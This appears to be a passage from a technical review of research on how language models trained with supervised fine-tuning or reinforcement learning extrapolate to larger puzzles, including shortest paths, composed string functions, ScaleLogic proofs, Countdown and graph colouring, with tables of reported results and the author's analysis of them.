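Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* to separate accumulated errors from a failure specific to longer problems. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. In the first of two training stages, the models saw ten million random walks across all the maps, including those used in later tests. The models learned which places were neighbours and could produce valid routes, but never the shortest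 ones.

In the second stage, the models learned from examples of shortest paths, each at most 20 steps long, on a single map with 2,000 places. The prompt named a start and a destination, and the model had to answer immediately with a list of compass directions, without a reasoning trace, a written plan or corrections. Any shortest route counted as correct.

On maps where the models had seen no shortest paths, success was above 90% for distances within the training range, so they had not simply memorised routes. But success fell on longer paths, in nearly the same way on the training map and on the new ones. Counting any valid route to the destination as correct, even if it was not the shortest, raised the scores but did not remove the decline.

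To explain the decline, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts, both short enough to be within the training range, and gave the model each part as a separate problem. It can fail on the whole path because one of the parts is too hard for it, or because it cannot put together two parts that it can solve. The probability of success on the whole path is

P(whole) = P(whole, if both parts are solved) × P(both parts solved) + P(whole solved, but not both parts)

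Their measurements were as follows.

| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path solved | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| A single part solved | 0.920 | 0.893 |
| Both parts solved | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole path solved, if both parts are | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Whole path solved, but not both parts | 0.082 | 0.061 |

As the paths grew, the chance of solving both parts fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.796. The chance of solving the whole path when both parts were solvable fell much further, from 0.811 to 0.589. If only the first chance had changed, success on the longer paths would have been about 71%, but it was 53%. Tong and colleagues call the main problem recursive instability, meaning that the model fails to keep applying a rule reliably over a longer path.

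The constant-slip model leads to the same conclusion. A whole path has as many steps as its two parts together, so at a constant slip rate the trained model should solve the whole as often as it solves both parts. It solved the whole less often, by 7 percentage points for the shorter paths and 27 for the longer ones. If we take the middle of each range as the typical length, the estimated slip rate for single parts, which were inside the training range, is about 0.65% per step in both groups. For whole paths, which were outside it, the estimate is about 1.0% per step for the shorter paths and 1.8% for the longer ones.

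One possible cause is how the model tracked its distance from the destination. Tong and colleagues trained a small separate network to estimate the remaining distance using the model's internal activity. On a new map, with distances of up to 20 steps sorted into ten bands, this network chose the right band up to 86% of the time. That is consistent with the model moving to whichever neighbour is closer to the destination. Such a rule would carry over to new maps, but a model that had only learned to represent distances of up to 20 steps might apply it badly at 35. The researchers did not test this explanation for the longer paths.

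Tong and colleagues took models that had already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trained them with a variant of GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a shortest path and 0 for anything else. With prolonged SFT, accuracy on long paths rose at first and then fell as the models overfitted to their examples. With reinforcement learning, it stayed stable for about 20 passes through the data but never exceeded the best SFT result. The two kinds of model made nearly the same kinds of error.

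Sampling ten answers and choosing the most common or the shortest one improved the scores somewhat, but accuracy still fell steeply with path length. If the model had a 53% chance of success on every attempt at every long path, at least one of ten answers would almost always be right. The modest improvement suggests that the model repeatedly failed on the same paths. With the shortest of ten answers, the models trained with reinforcement learning only matched what the SFT models achieved with a single answer.

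The composition of the training data made a much bigger difference. When paths of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training examples, success on 30-step paths rose to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding 80-step paths made the results worse. The experiment used SFT, which is only one way to train close to a model's limit. With 34-step paths in the training data, a 30-step path lies inside the training range, so the result shows that a few examples can extend that range, but not that the model could then go beyond 34 steps.

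### How far the result applies to models that write out their reasoning

Most models trained on puzzles with RLVR differ from these small transformers in ways that matter for extrapolation. They start from extensive pretraining and can write down intermediate results, compare alternatives and backtrack before they answer. In the shortest-path task, the small transformers could not take back a wrong direction. Tong and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning added so little because it should help most when solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and a shortest path is easy to compute. Countdown is closer to the favourable case because it has millions of search paths and its solutions are trivial to check.

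Reinforcement learning can produce a general procedure in at least one simple setting when the model writes out its steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers rewarded only for their final answers learned to follow a chain from one link to the next. They solved every test example, including ones more complex than any in training. The task has an efficient step-by-step solution and requires little search, so the result does not show that the same would happen on harder puzzles.

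Writing out the steps can also make extrapolation worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether logical statements were true, either at once or after writing a proof. They trained on examples with proofs up to the median length and tested on examples with longer ones. Writing proofs generally helped on varied statements with fairly short proofs. On a narrow family of statements with very long proofs, however, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote proofs did up to 50 percentage points worse than one that didn't, and failing to finish the proof became a serious problem. A program produced the training proofs, and the researchers caution that models which learn their own reasoning through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

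In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) also found a theoretical limit. With a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, transformers can learn to continue correctly in reasoning traces longer than those in training only for problems in TC⁰, a class that highly parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve. The main obstacles are copying repeatedly and finding the most recent occurrence of a symbol, which both become harder as the text grows. The limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, because the model then has new symbols to mark its place. In experiments, such markers also improved extrapolation on hard problems.

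A model can avoid part of the difficulty by limiting how much text it handles at once. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model reasoned in segments and carried forward only a summary of each. The total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, while the segments stayed about the same length. The paper describes this as much simpler than ordinary length generalization, because the model never has to handle more text at once than it is used to. It is therefore worth recording how much text the model handles at once in a test of size extrapolation, along with the puzzle size and the number of steps.

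## Longer chains and deeper proofs

One way to make a puzzle larger is to add steps, each using the result of the one before. Researchers have built such chains from string operations, logical rules and existing mathematics problems.

### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 string-changing functions to the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One function deletes adjacent repeats, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another puts brackets around every character, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". The functions have meaningless names such as func_16. The model has to predict the final string without running any code. The size of a problem is the number of nested functions.

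The training had two stages. In the first, the model saw a function's code and worked out its output for sample strings. The researchers kept the correct answers, removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so it had to memorise what each function does. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with the code still hidden and a reward only for the correct final string. In this stage, the researchers trained the model on compositions of one group of functions and tested it on compositions of a separate group, so memorising particular pairs of functions would not help.

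| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation of the model's own correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Training on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90% but barely helped with longer compositions. Training on pairs, with or without single functions mixed in, raised accuracy from about 5% to as much as 30% with three functions, and from about 1% to as much as 15% with four. Three and four functions correspond to extrapolation ratios of 1.5 and 2. With five functions, the model trained on both singles and pairs was only about 4 percentage points ahead of the first-stage model.

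The imitation method was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the pairs, the researchers fine-tune it on its correct attempts, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely, and it draws new attempts after every small update. The comparison does not show how much each of these two differences matters. It does show that training on correct solutions to pairs was not enough, because the imitating model failed on most new pairs too.

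Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k at each depth. With one or two functions, the trained model's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues found in released models. With five functions, the advantage grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. A final string is hard to guess, so this is good evidence that the training did more than make the first-stage model's existing solutions more frequent.

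The types of errors changed as well. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify answers to problems with three functions. Before any training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting altogether and over 35% misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common failure (55%) was a mistake inside a single function.

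Even so, accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate per function would predict. A score of 64% with two functions implies 80% accuracy on each, which would give 51% with three and 41% with four. The actual scores were at most 30% and about 15%, so each extra function roughly halved accuracy. This may be because the strings get longer. The bracket function triples the length of its input and several others double it, so later functions may have far more characters to process. Even a model with a sound procedure would then make more mistakes on the later steps. Keeping the strings equally long at every depth would show how much of the decline this explains.

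Some of what the model learned from strings carried over to Countdown. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on both the string functions and the basic skills of Countdown, then used reinforcement learning to train it only on strings. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown rose from about 17% to 35% when the string training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions alone. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs reached about 6%, and the others were close to zero.

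### Why practising single steps is not enough

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the same functions with the same base model. They added ten routing mechanisms, or rules for what each function receives as input. For example, the third function in a chain might receive only the first result, or the first and second joined together. They first fine-tuned the model on correct three-step solutions. Then they ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-step compounds, and tested the resulting models on four-step compounds.

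| Training | Accuracy at four steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.8% | 47% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on single steps | 14.8% | 62% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on three-step compounds | 42.6% | 81% |

The last column is the fourth root of the accuracy, which is the success rate per step if all steps are equally hard. Kong and colleagues attribute the difference between 14.8% and 42.6% to passing results between steps. In a compound problem, the model has to pick the right intermediate result, copy it accurately and use it in the next function. A problem with one function never requires this, so the reward cannot improve it.

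Part of the gap may simply come from the amount of practice. A three-step problem applies three functions, so the model trained on compounds got about three times as much practice over 300 training steps. Another experiment in the study suggests that the kind of practice matters too. After the researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning, putting them back as single-function problems recovered some of the lost accuracy but did not carry over well to deeper compositions. Putting them back inside compositions recovered much more. Even a model that only ever saw three-step problems gained 43.7 points on single functions through reinforcement learning.

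The same asymmetry appears in tasks on data structures such as lists and search trees. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations. Training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Training on single operations helped only slightly on sequences that repeated one operation, and hardly at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. Models from two other families showed the same pattern on the mixed sequences.

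He and colleagues give two reasons: errors accumulate over a sequence, and the model reaches intermediate states that its single-step training may not have covered. Their hardest task was building a segment tree, which requires working on separate branches of a calculation and combining them later. All the models were nearly perfect on the individual steps. On the full task, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as size increased, and the accuracy of the one trained on full tasks also declined sharply. At each merge, the model has to retrieve results from much earlier in its text, which proved harder than carrying the latest result forward.

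They also fine-tuned a model on step-by-step solutions written by a program. It did well at the training sizes and much worse beyond them, while reinforcement learning held up better. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar advantage on questions that link several facts. As chains got longer, performance fell less steeply after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning on composed questions. But four- and five-link questions made up 20% of its training data, so the result concerns chain lengths that were rare in training, not ones beyond the training range.

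A model's prior knowledge limits what reinforcement learning can add. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on chains of additions and multiplications in an unfamiliar number system. In half the problems it had to calculate the result, and in the other half it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on problems with two to five steps, then reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine. If the fine-tuning examples all worked forwards, accuracy levelled off at about 60%, and if they all worked backwards, at about 50%. If the examples included both methods, the model learned which method suited each problem and reached at least 95%.

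Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge during reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues describe composition as a new skill, but their model already knew every function and learned to apply several in sequence, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. In both studies, reinforcement learning let a model carry out longer calculations using operations it had already learned, and neither study shows a model inventing new operations.

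### How ScaleLogic builds a proof

Logical proofs require the model to decide what to do next, unlike string functions, which come in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues built ScaleLogic, a generator that gives a model a list of facts and rules and several candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows.

The generator picks B conclusions and works backwards from each to build a proof tree. It adds a rule that leads to the conclusion, then a rule that leads to that rule's premise, and so on until the tree reaches the chosen depth D. The premises at the bottom become given facts. Every new premise uses a property that appears nowhere else, so each conclusion has only one possible proof.

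The generator then leaves one tree intact and breaks each of the others by deleting one randomly chosen fact or rule. In logics with negation, it sometimes reverses part of the fact or rule instead, for instance turning "Alice is a cat" into "Alice is not a cat". Each conclusion had only one proof, so a single change makes it unprovable. The generator also adds up to five irrelevant rules, shuffles everything and replaces the properties with random five-letter words. The wrong candidates therefore look just like the right one, and the model may have to follow a long chain before it finds the gap.

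Most of the experiments used four candidates, so guessing scores 25%. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with a conventional theorem prover, which confirmed all the answers.

The depth of the proof and the richness of the logic are separate settings. There are five logics, each of which adds one kind of rule to the previous one:

| Logic | Form of the added rule | γ | Training steps for twice the depth | Computation for twice the depth |
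|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If A, then B | 1.05 | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
| + Conjunction | If A and B, then C | 1.67 | × 3.2 | × 4.8 |
| + Negation | If A, then not B | 1.77 | × 3.4 | × 4.8 |
| + Disjunction | If A, then B or C | 2.11 | × 4.3 | × 6.1 |
| + Quantification | Anyone who is A is B | 2.60 | × 6.1 | × 8.7 |

When a problem uses only implication, finding a proof is the same as finding a path through a graph. With conjunction, the model has to establish two premises before it can use a rule. With disjunction, it has two possibilities and must either rule one out or show that both lead to the same conclusion. Quantified rules apply to everyone in the problem, so the model has to work out whom to apply them to and may need the same rule more than once.

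### What deeper proofs cost in training

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with its thinking mode off. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only the final answer. For each target depth D, they trained a separate copy on an even mix of depths from 1 to D and counted the training steps T until it scored 90% on new problems from the same mix. In every logic, the results closely fitted a power law:

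T = a × D^γ

The constant a scales the number of steps T at every depth, and the exponent γ determines how quickly T grows with depth. Doubling the depth multiplies T by 2^γ, whatever the value of a. With implication only, γ is 1.05, so a model needs roughly twice as many steps (2^1.05 ≈ 2.1) to learn proofs twice as deep. The measured values were 12 steps for depth 16, 27 for depth 32 and 53 for depth 64. With quantification, γ is 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplies the steps by about 6.1. Learning these proofs at depth 8 took 98 steps, more than the 80 needed for implication-only proofs at depth 96.

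Counting only training steps underestimates the computation needed for deeper problems, because models write longer answers to them. When Wang and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead, the exponents rose to between 1.44 and 3.12, which gives the last column of the table. With quantification, doubling the depth takes almost nine times as much computation.

Whether training can keep extending a model's range depends partly on how the training required grows with proof depth. If it grew exponentially, each extra level would multiply it by the same factor, and deep proofs would soon be impractical. A power law fitted better than an exponential in all five logics. The exponents were also higher for richer logics on the larger Qwen3-8B, rising from 0.99 to 2.53, and in the three logics tested on Ministral3-3B. However, each fit covers a limited range of depths, only 4 to 14 for quantification,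 and the main results come from one run per depth.

The 90% threshold also applies to accuracy averaged over depths. When D is 10, a model that solved everything up to depth 9 and guessed at depth 10 would score 92.5%. The law therefore describes what it takes to master most of a range of depths, and a model that meets the threshold may still be weak at the deepest level.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training problems in the conjunction logic. Uniform training used the even mix described above. Hardest-only training used only problems of depth D. The curriculum began with depths up to 8 and raised the maximum by 4 whenever recent training accuracy reached 70%.

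| Training problems | γ | Steps for twice the depth | Steps for four times the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 1.33 | × 2.5 | × 6.3 |
| Uniform | 1.70 | × 3.2 | × 11 |
| Hardest only | 2.36 | × 5.1 | × 26 |

The difference between the methods grows with depth. In the quantification logic a curriculum lowered the exponent less dramatically, from 2.60 to 2.30.

Wang and colleagues link the savings to when the models began to write long reasoning traces. With a curriculum, these traces appeared at about the same point in training for every target depth. With the other two methods, they appeared later for deeper targets, and accuracy stayed low until then. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns useful patterns more easily on shallow problems and can then extend them.

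The multiple-choice format probably makes training on only the hardest problems worse. A model that guesses among four candidates is right a quarter of the time, and all eight attempts at a problem are wrong only about 10% of the time. Most groups therefore contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO or DAPO reinforces the right ones. But on problems far beyond the model's ability, the right answers are lucky guesses, so the updates contain little information about good reasoning.

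### How far the trained models reach

Wang and colleagues tested size extrapolation by giving the models trained on quantification problems deeper problems than they had seen in training. They raised the token budget from 8,192 in training to 32,768 so that long answers would fit. Models trained on deeper problems stayed accurate to greater depths. For the two models trained on the deepest problems, up to depths 12 and 14, accuracy followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the extrapolation ratio (test depth divided by maximum training depth). It approached chance at a ratio of about 3, or depths of roughly 36 and 42.

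At depth 28, twice the deepest training depth, a trained model scored 40%, where guessing scores 25%. A model that solves a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest scores s + (1 − s)/4, so 40% corresponds to solving only 20% of the problems.

If slips had accumulated at a constant rate, accuracy would have declined more slowly. The generator limits the number of rules in a tree, so the length of a proof grows roughly in proportion to its depth. If a model solves 87% of problems at depth 14 and correct guesses raise its score to 90%, then at a constant slip rate it would solve 75% at depth 28 and 65% at depth 42. With guesses, it would score 81% and 74%. The score at depth 14 may have been lower than the average over the range, but even a model that scored only 70% there would be expected to score 52% at depth 28 and 41% at depth 42.

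A shortcut could also account for scores between 25% and 50%. The generator chooses the broken fact or rule at random, so some breaks are close to the conclusion and easy to find. In the simplest logic, where each tree is a single chain, a model that could follow a chain back only 14 steps would find almost every break at depth 14. At depth 28 it would find about half of them, and by guessing among the remaining candidates it would score about 47%. At depth 42 it would score about 37%. The trained model's 40% at depth 28 therefore doesn't show that it completed any 28-step derivations. Asking for the proof as well as the answer would show whether it did.

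Good evidence suggests that models can write real proofs for problems within their training range. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the reasoning behind correct answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems up to depth 8. Of the roughly 89,000 statements the model made, 94.6% followed from the given facts, and in 89.4% of the answers the conclusion followed from the model's earlier statements. The reward did not depend on these intermediate steps. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on ready-made proofs using the same number of training sequences, scored 97% on new problems, against 90% for the first. But the second copy's average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49% to 24%, while the first model's average rose to 56%.

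A lack of tokens probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The deepest model had learned to solve most problems up to depth 14 within 8,192 tokens. The test budget was four times as large, so answers that grew in proportion to depth would still have fit at three times the depth. But they would have been much longer than any the model had written in training, which can itself cause errors.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of long reasoning is "not fundamental to the underlying architecture" and that better training and data could overcome it. Their scaling results partly support this. The same network learned deeper proofs when it trained on them, and the resources required did not jump suddenly within the depths tested. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports similar evidence. Training with GRPO on two- and four-step questions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on six-step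 questions but only 7 on eight-step questions. Including eight-step questions in the training closed most of the remaining gap at eight steps.

But both studies found that training at one depth helps less and less at greater depths. A model with a general procedure would not need new training for each range of sizes, as long as it had room to write. The ScaleLogic models learned something that works beyond their training range, but only for a limited distance. If the ratio of 3 held at all depths, extending a model's reach tenfold would mean training on proofs ten times as deep. At an exponent of 2.60, this would take about 400 times as many steps, assuming the power law continued far beyond the measured depths. More training can move the limit, but these results don't show whether any amount of this kind of training would remove it, or whether the architecture imposes a separate limit at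 greater depths.

### Six larger models on the same proofs

Wang and colleagues also tested six released models, without training them on ScaleLogic, on quantification problems of depths 4 to 32. Each model got 30 problems per depth and could write up to 65,536 tokens. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, which did not write long reasoning traces, fell to near chance by depths 8 and 20 respectively. The four reasoning models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, stayed accurate to greater depths but declined markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5 matched the trained 4-billion-parameter model's 40% accuracy at depth 28, and only Qwen3.5 was still above chance at depth 32.

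With 30 problems, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the ranking at any one depth is uncertain. All six models also predate the strongest ones of late 2026. The comparison shows how much targeted practice can improve a small model. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation. Nobody outside the companies knows what sizes of similar problems the larger models were trained on, so a decline beyond depth 12 cannot be compared with their training range.

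## Larger searches: number puzzles, graph colouring and grids

In Countdown, the model has to choose each operation itself, whereas a problem that chains string functions specifies every step. Each extra number adds only one operation to the solution, but the possible search paths soon become too many for any model to write out, so success depends on which ones it tries. The same is true of graph colouring, scrambled cubes and logic grids.

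### Countdown with five and six numbers

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 419,000 Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. They tested the models on 5,580 puzzles with five numbers and 3,494 with six (extrapolation ratios of 1.25 and 1.5). Each model gave 32 answers to every puzzle. Each cell of the table lists the results for the three models, from smallest to largest.

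| Numbers in the puzzle | Correct answers | Puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts | Puzzles solved in all 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 99%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 97%, 93%, 99% |
| 4 | 82%, 81%, 86% | 93%, 94%, 98% | 60%, 56%, 61% |
| 5 | 36%, 39%, 46% | 68%, 68%, 75% | 13%, 12%, 15% |
| 6 | 10%, 18%, 17% | 41%, 45%, 45% | 0%, 2%, 2% |

Training the largest model on smaller puzzles raised the share of five-number puzzles it solved within 32 attempts from 8% to 75%, and the share of six-number puzzles from 2% to 45%. The model clearly learned something that also works on larger puzzles than it trained on.

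The models did not learn to solve larger puzzles reliably. Only 17% of the largest model's answers to six-number puzzles were correct. In 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 45% of them at least once. It would have solved more than 99% if it had a 17% chance on every puzzle, so its correct answers were concentrated on some of the puzzles. On the puzzles that it solved at least once, it was right 88% of the time with four numbers, 61% with five and 38% with six. The share of puzzles that it never solved also rose as the puzzles grew.

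This steep decline must come mostly from difficulty in finding the right expression, not in calculating it. If arithmetic slips caused all the errors, the 86% accuracy on four numbers, which take three operations, would imply about 95% accuracy per operation. At that rate, the model would have scored 82% on five numbers and 78% on six, but it scored only 46% and 17%.

A skill learned on four numbers can help with five. To make 25 from 9, 4, 3, 2 and 2, a model that decides to add the 9 at the end needs to make 16 from the other four numbers, which it can do with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park and colleagues describe this as combining two skills, splitting a puzzle into parts and solving each part with its own target. With six numbers, the model has to set aside two numbers correctly before it reaches a puzzle of a familiar size, and a wrong choice may leave it with a smaller puzzle that has no solution.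 A model that works this way and systematically returns to earlier choices has a general procedure, but it can still reach its output limit before it finds the right split. The low scores on six numbers are therefore consistent with either a sound method or a shortcut that works only on some puzzles.

The six-number results come from a single training run per model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the table shows versions saved just before the training reward began to fall. By the end of training, the share of puzzles solved within 32 attempts had dropped from 98% to 92% on four numbers, from 75% to 61% on five and from 45% to 41% on six. Since the share fell even on four numbers, the model was getting worse overall rather than specialising in small puzzles.

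Park and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the smallest model, using correct expressions for the same Countdown training puzzles. The fine-tuned model solved 82% of four-number puzzles within 32 attempts but only 33% of five-number ones, compared with 93% and 68% after reinforcement learning. But it had learned to give an expression immediately, without trying others first. A second version, trained on examples with several attempts, solved only 25% of four-number puzzles and 4% of five-number ones. The wrong attempts in those examples were random, so they did not demonstrate a sensible search. A model that imitated a good search method might have extrapolated better than either version. In the shortest-path experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning never beat the best result from supervised fine-tuning.

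### Why the shape of a solution matters

Every Countdown solution can be drawn as a tree. The last operation is at the top and joins two parts. Each part is either a single number or a smaller expression with its own last operation.

In (5 + 1) × (7 − 3) = 24, the multiplication is done last and has two numbers on each side, so the tree is balanced. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, which has the shape A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the leftmost division is done last and has one number on its left and three on its right, so the tree is right-heavy. A left-heavy tree, such as (A + B) × C − D, has three numbers on the left and one on the right. Addition and multiplication give the same result in either order, so Park and colleagues always put the part with more numbers first for those operations. Right-heavy shapes therefore exist only when the last operation is subtraction or division.

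A balanced puzzle splits into two easy ones. To make 24 from 5, 1, 7 and 3, a player can look for one pair that makes 6 and another that makes 4. The puzzle with 8, 3, 8 and 3 has no such split. The player has to see that 8 divided by 1/3 is 24, and then that 3 minus 8/3 is 1/3. Each step depends on the one below it, and the expression tree has three levels of operations instead of two.

Left-heavy trees with four numbers also have three levels, but they suit a model that writes from left to right, because it can keep a running result and choose the last operation based on how far that result is from the target. But with A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model has to write "A ÷ (" before it writes the bracketed expression that makes this a good choice. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck.

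They measured the effect by calculating how often a model's final answers of each shape were correct on four-number puzzles. The table gives the averages by type of tree.

| Last operation | Type of tree | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |
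| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

All three models did best on balanced trees. There is weaker evidence that right-heavy trees are harder than left-heavy ones. The smallest model did much worse on right-heavy trees, especially with division, but the difference was at most three percentage points for the other two, and the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy subtractions. Results for right-heavy trees also varied widely between training runs of the larger models.

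Park and colleagues tested their explanation by training the 3-billion-parameter model to write the operation before both of its parts, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). In this notation, a model has to plan ahead for left-heavy trees as well. Balanced trees were still easiest, and the difference between left-heavy and right-heavy trees mostly disappeared. This fits the explanation, but the same model's difference in ordinary notation was already only one or two points by the end of training.

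The order of difficulty seems to depend on the training method. The model that learned to imitate correct expressions, without trial and error, mastered right-heavy four-number shapes first and balanced ones last. If right-heavy puzzles were harder for every learner, this model should not have mastered them first.

### Larger puzzles and new shapes

A five-number puzzle is larger than any the model trained on, and its solution also has a new shape, so a failure could come from either change. To separate the two, Park and colleagues kept the size within the training range and withheld 15 shapes from training. These were A ÷ B + C, the six four-number shapes that contain it, and eight more that turn into it once the model has combined two of the numbers.

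The table shows some of the results for the smallest model, which gave 1,024 answers to each of ten puzzles per shape. It lists how many correct answers used the withheld shape on puzzles built from that shape.

| Withheld shape | Before training | After training on other shapes | Share of 10,240 answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ÷ B + C | 127 | 5,631 | 55% |
| A ÷ B + C ÷ D | 24 | 7,159 | 70% |
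| A ÷ (B + C) + D | 0 | 619 | 6% |
| A ÷ (B ÷ C + D) | 0 | 438 | 4% |
| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 0 | 21 | 0.2% |

The base model could write all of these shapes but rarely used them on the right puzzles. After training, it used every withheld shape on the right puzzles more often, although it had never been rewarded for any of them, so it must have combined what it learned from other shapes. The gains were very uneven. Some of these puzzles also have solutions of other shapes, so a low count does not mean that the model failed to solve them.

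The variety of shapes in training also affected results on larger puzzles. When Park and colleagues trained the smallest model on a random half of the shapes, it solved 52% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, compared with 68% after training on all of them. Part of the difference may be due to the smaller number of training puzzles. This model also needed some hard puzzles in training to learn anything that could extrapolate. None of three training runs on three-number puzzles alone got past earning only the formatting reward. All three runs on four-number puzzles alone succeeded, but all three runs without the right-heavy shapes failed.

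Producing a shape is much easier than using it correctly. Park and colleagues count a shape as present if it appears at least once in a model's final answers, and as reliable if at least 80% of the answers with that shape are correct. On five-number puzzles, the smallest model soon produced most of the 558 possible shapes, but the number of reliable shapes grew much more slowly. A test that only checks whether a model can write the required expression would therefore overestimate what it has learned.

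The paper attributes the models' failures to the structure of a solution and not just its length. The results partly support this, since balanced shapes were also the easiest on five-number puzzles and right-heavy ones the hardest. But the two causes are hard to separate completely, because a tree for five numbers needs at least three levels, while a balanced tree for four needs only two. Accuracy also fell much more between four and six numbers than the differences between shapes would suggest. Size seems to matter in its own right, because a larger puzzle gives the model more ways to split it wrongly.

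A similar preference for balance may exist in mathematical proofs. Park and colleagues studied Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and focused on proofs that begin by dividing the task in two. In the model's supervised fine-tuning examples, 35% of these proofs had most of the work in the second part. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 29% on problems from the same source. The change may have another cause, because the version of the model from before reinforcement learning was not available for comparison.

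### Graph colouring with 15 and 20 vertices

Wu and colleagues sampled thousands of answers per puzzle, so their data help show whether a trained model's success on larger puzzles is new or was only very rare before training. Their base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, had gone through prolonged reinforcement learning on many tasks, including some from Reasoning Gym.

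The table gives the share of graphs that each model coloured correctly at least once.

| Attempts per graph | 15 vertices, base | 15 vertices, trained | 20 vertices, base | 20 vertices, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 38.2% | 100% | 2.3% | 100% |
| 64 | 84.1% | 100% | 18.7% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 36.6% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 40.6% | 100% |
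| 2,048 | – | – | 76.2% | 100% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 90.1% | 100% |

At 20 vertices, training raised success with one attempt per graph from 0% to 88.1%. The base model could already produce correct colourings for most of these graphs, since it reached 90.1% with 4,096 attempts. Training therefore made correct colourings far more frequent rather than adding a new ability. The base model's 2.3% with eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 0.3% per attempt, so it could occasionally succeed on one attempt despite the 0% in the first row.

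Increasing the graphs from 15 to 20 vertices made the task much harder for the base model than for the trained one. To colour half of the graphs, the base model needed between 8 and 16 attempts at 15 vertices but between 1,024 and 2,048 at 20, roughly a hundred times as many. The trained model's success rate with a single attempt fell only from 100% to 88.1%. If the chance of error at each vertex were constant, the base model's success rate would have fallen from 10% at 15 vertices to 4.6% at 20, which is over ten times its estimated rate at that size.

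One possible reason is that the base model could do most parts of the task but seldom got them all right together. Wu and colleagues suggest this for graph colouring, which requires many local choices that fit together. Rewarding complete solutions could have made the model more reliable at getting every part right in the same attempt. They also suggest that training may have taught the model to follow the required answer format. However, their checking already accepted several formats that the base model tended to use, so format alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

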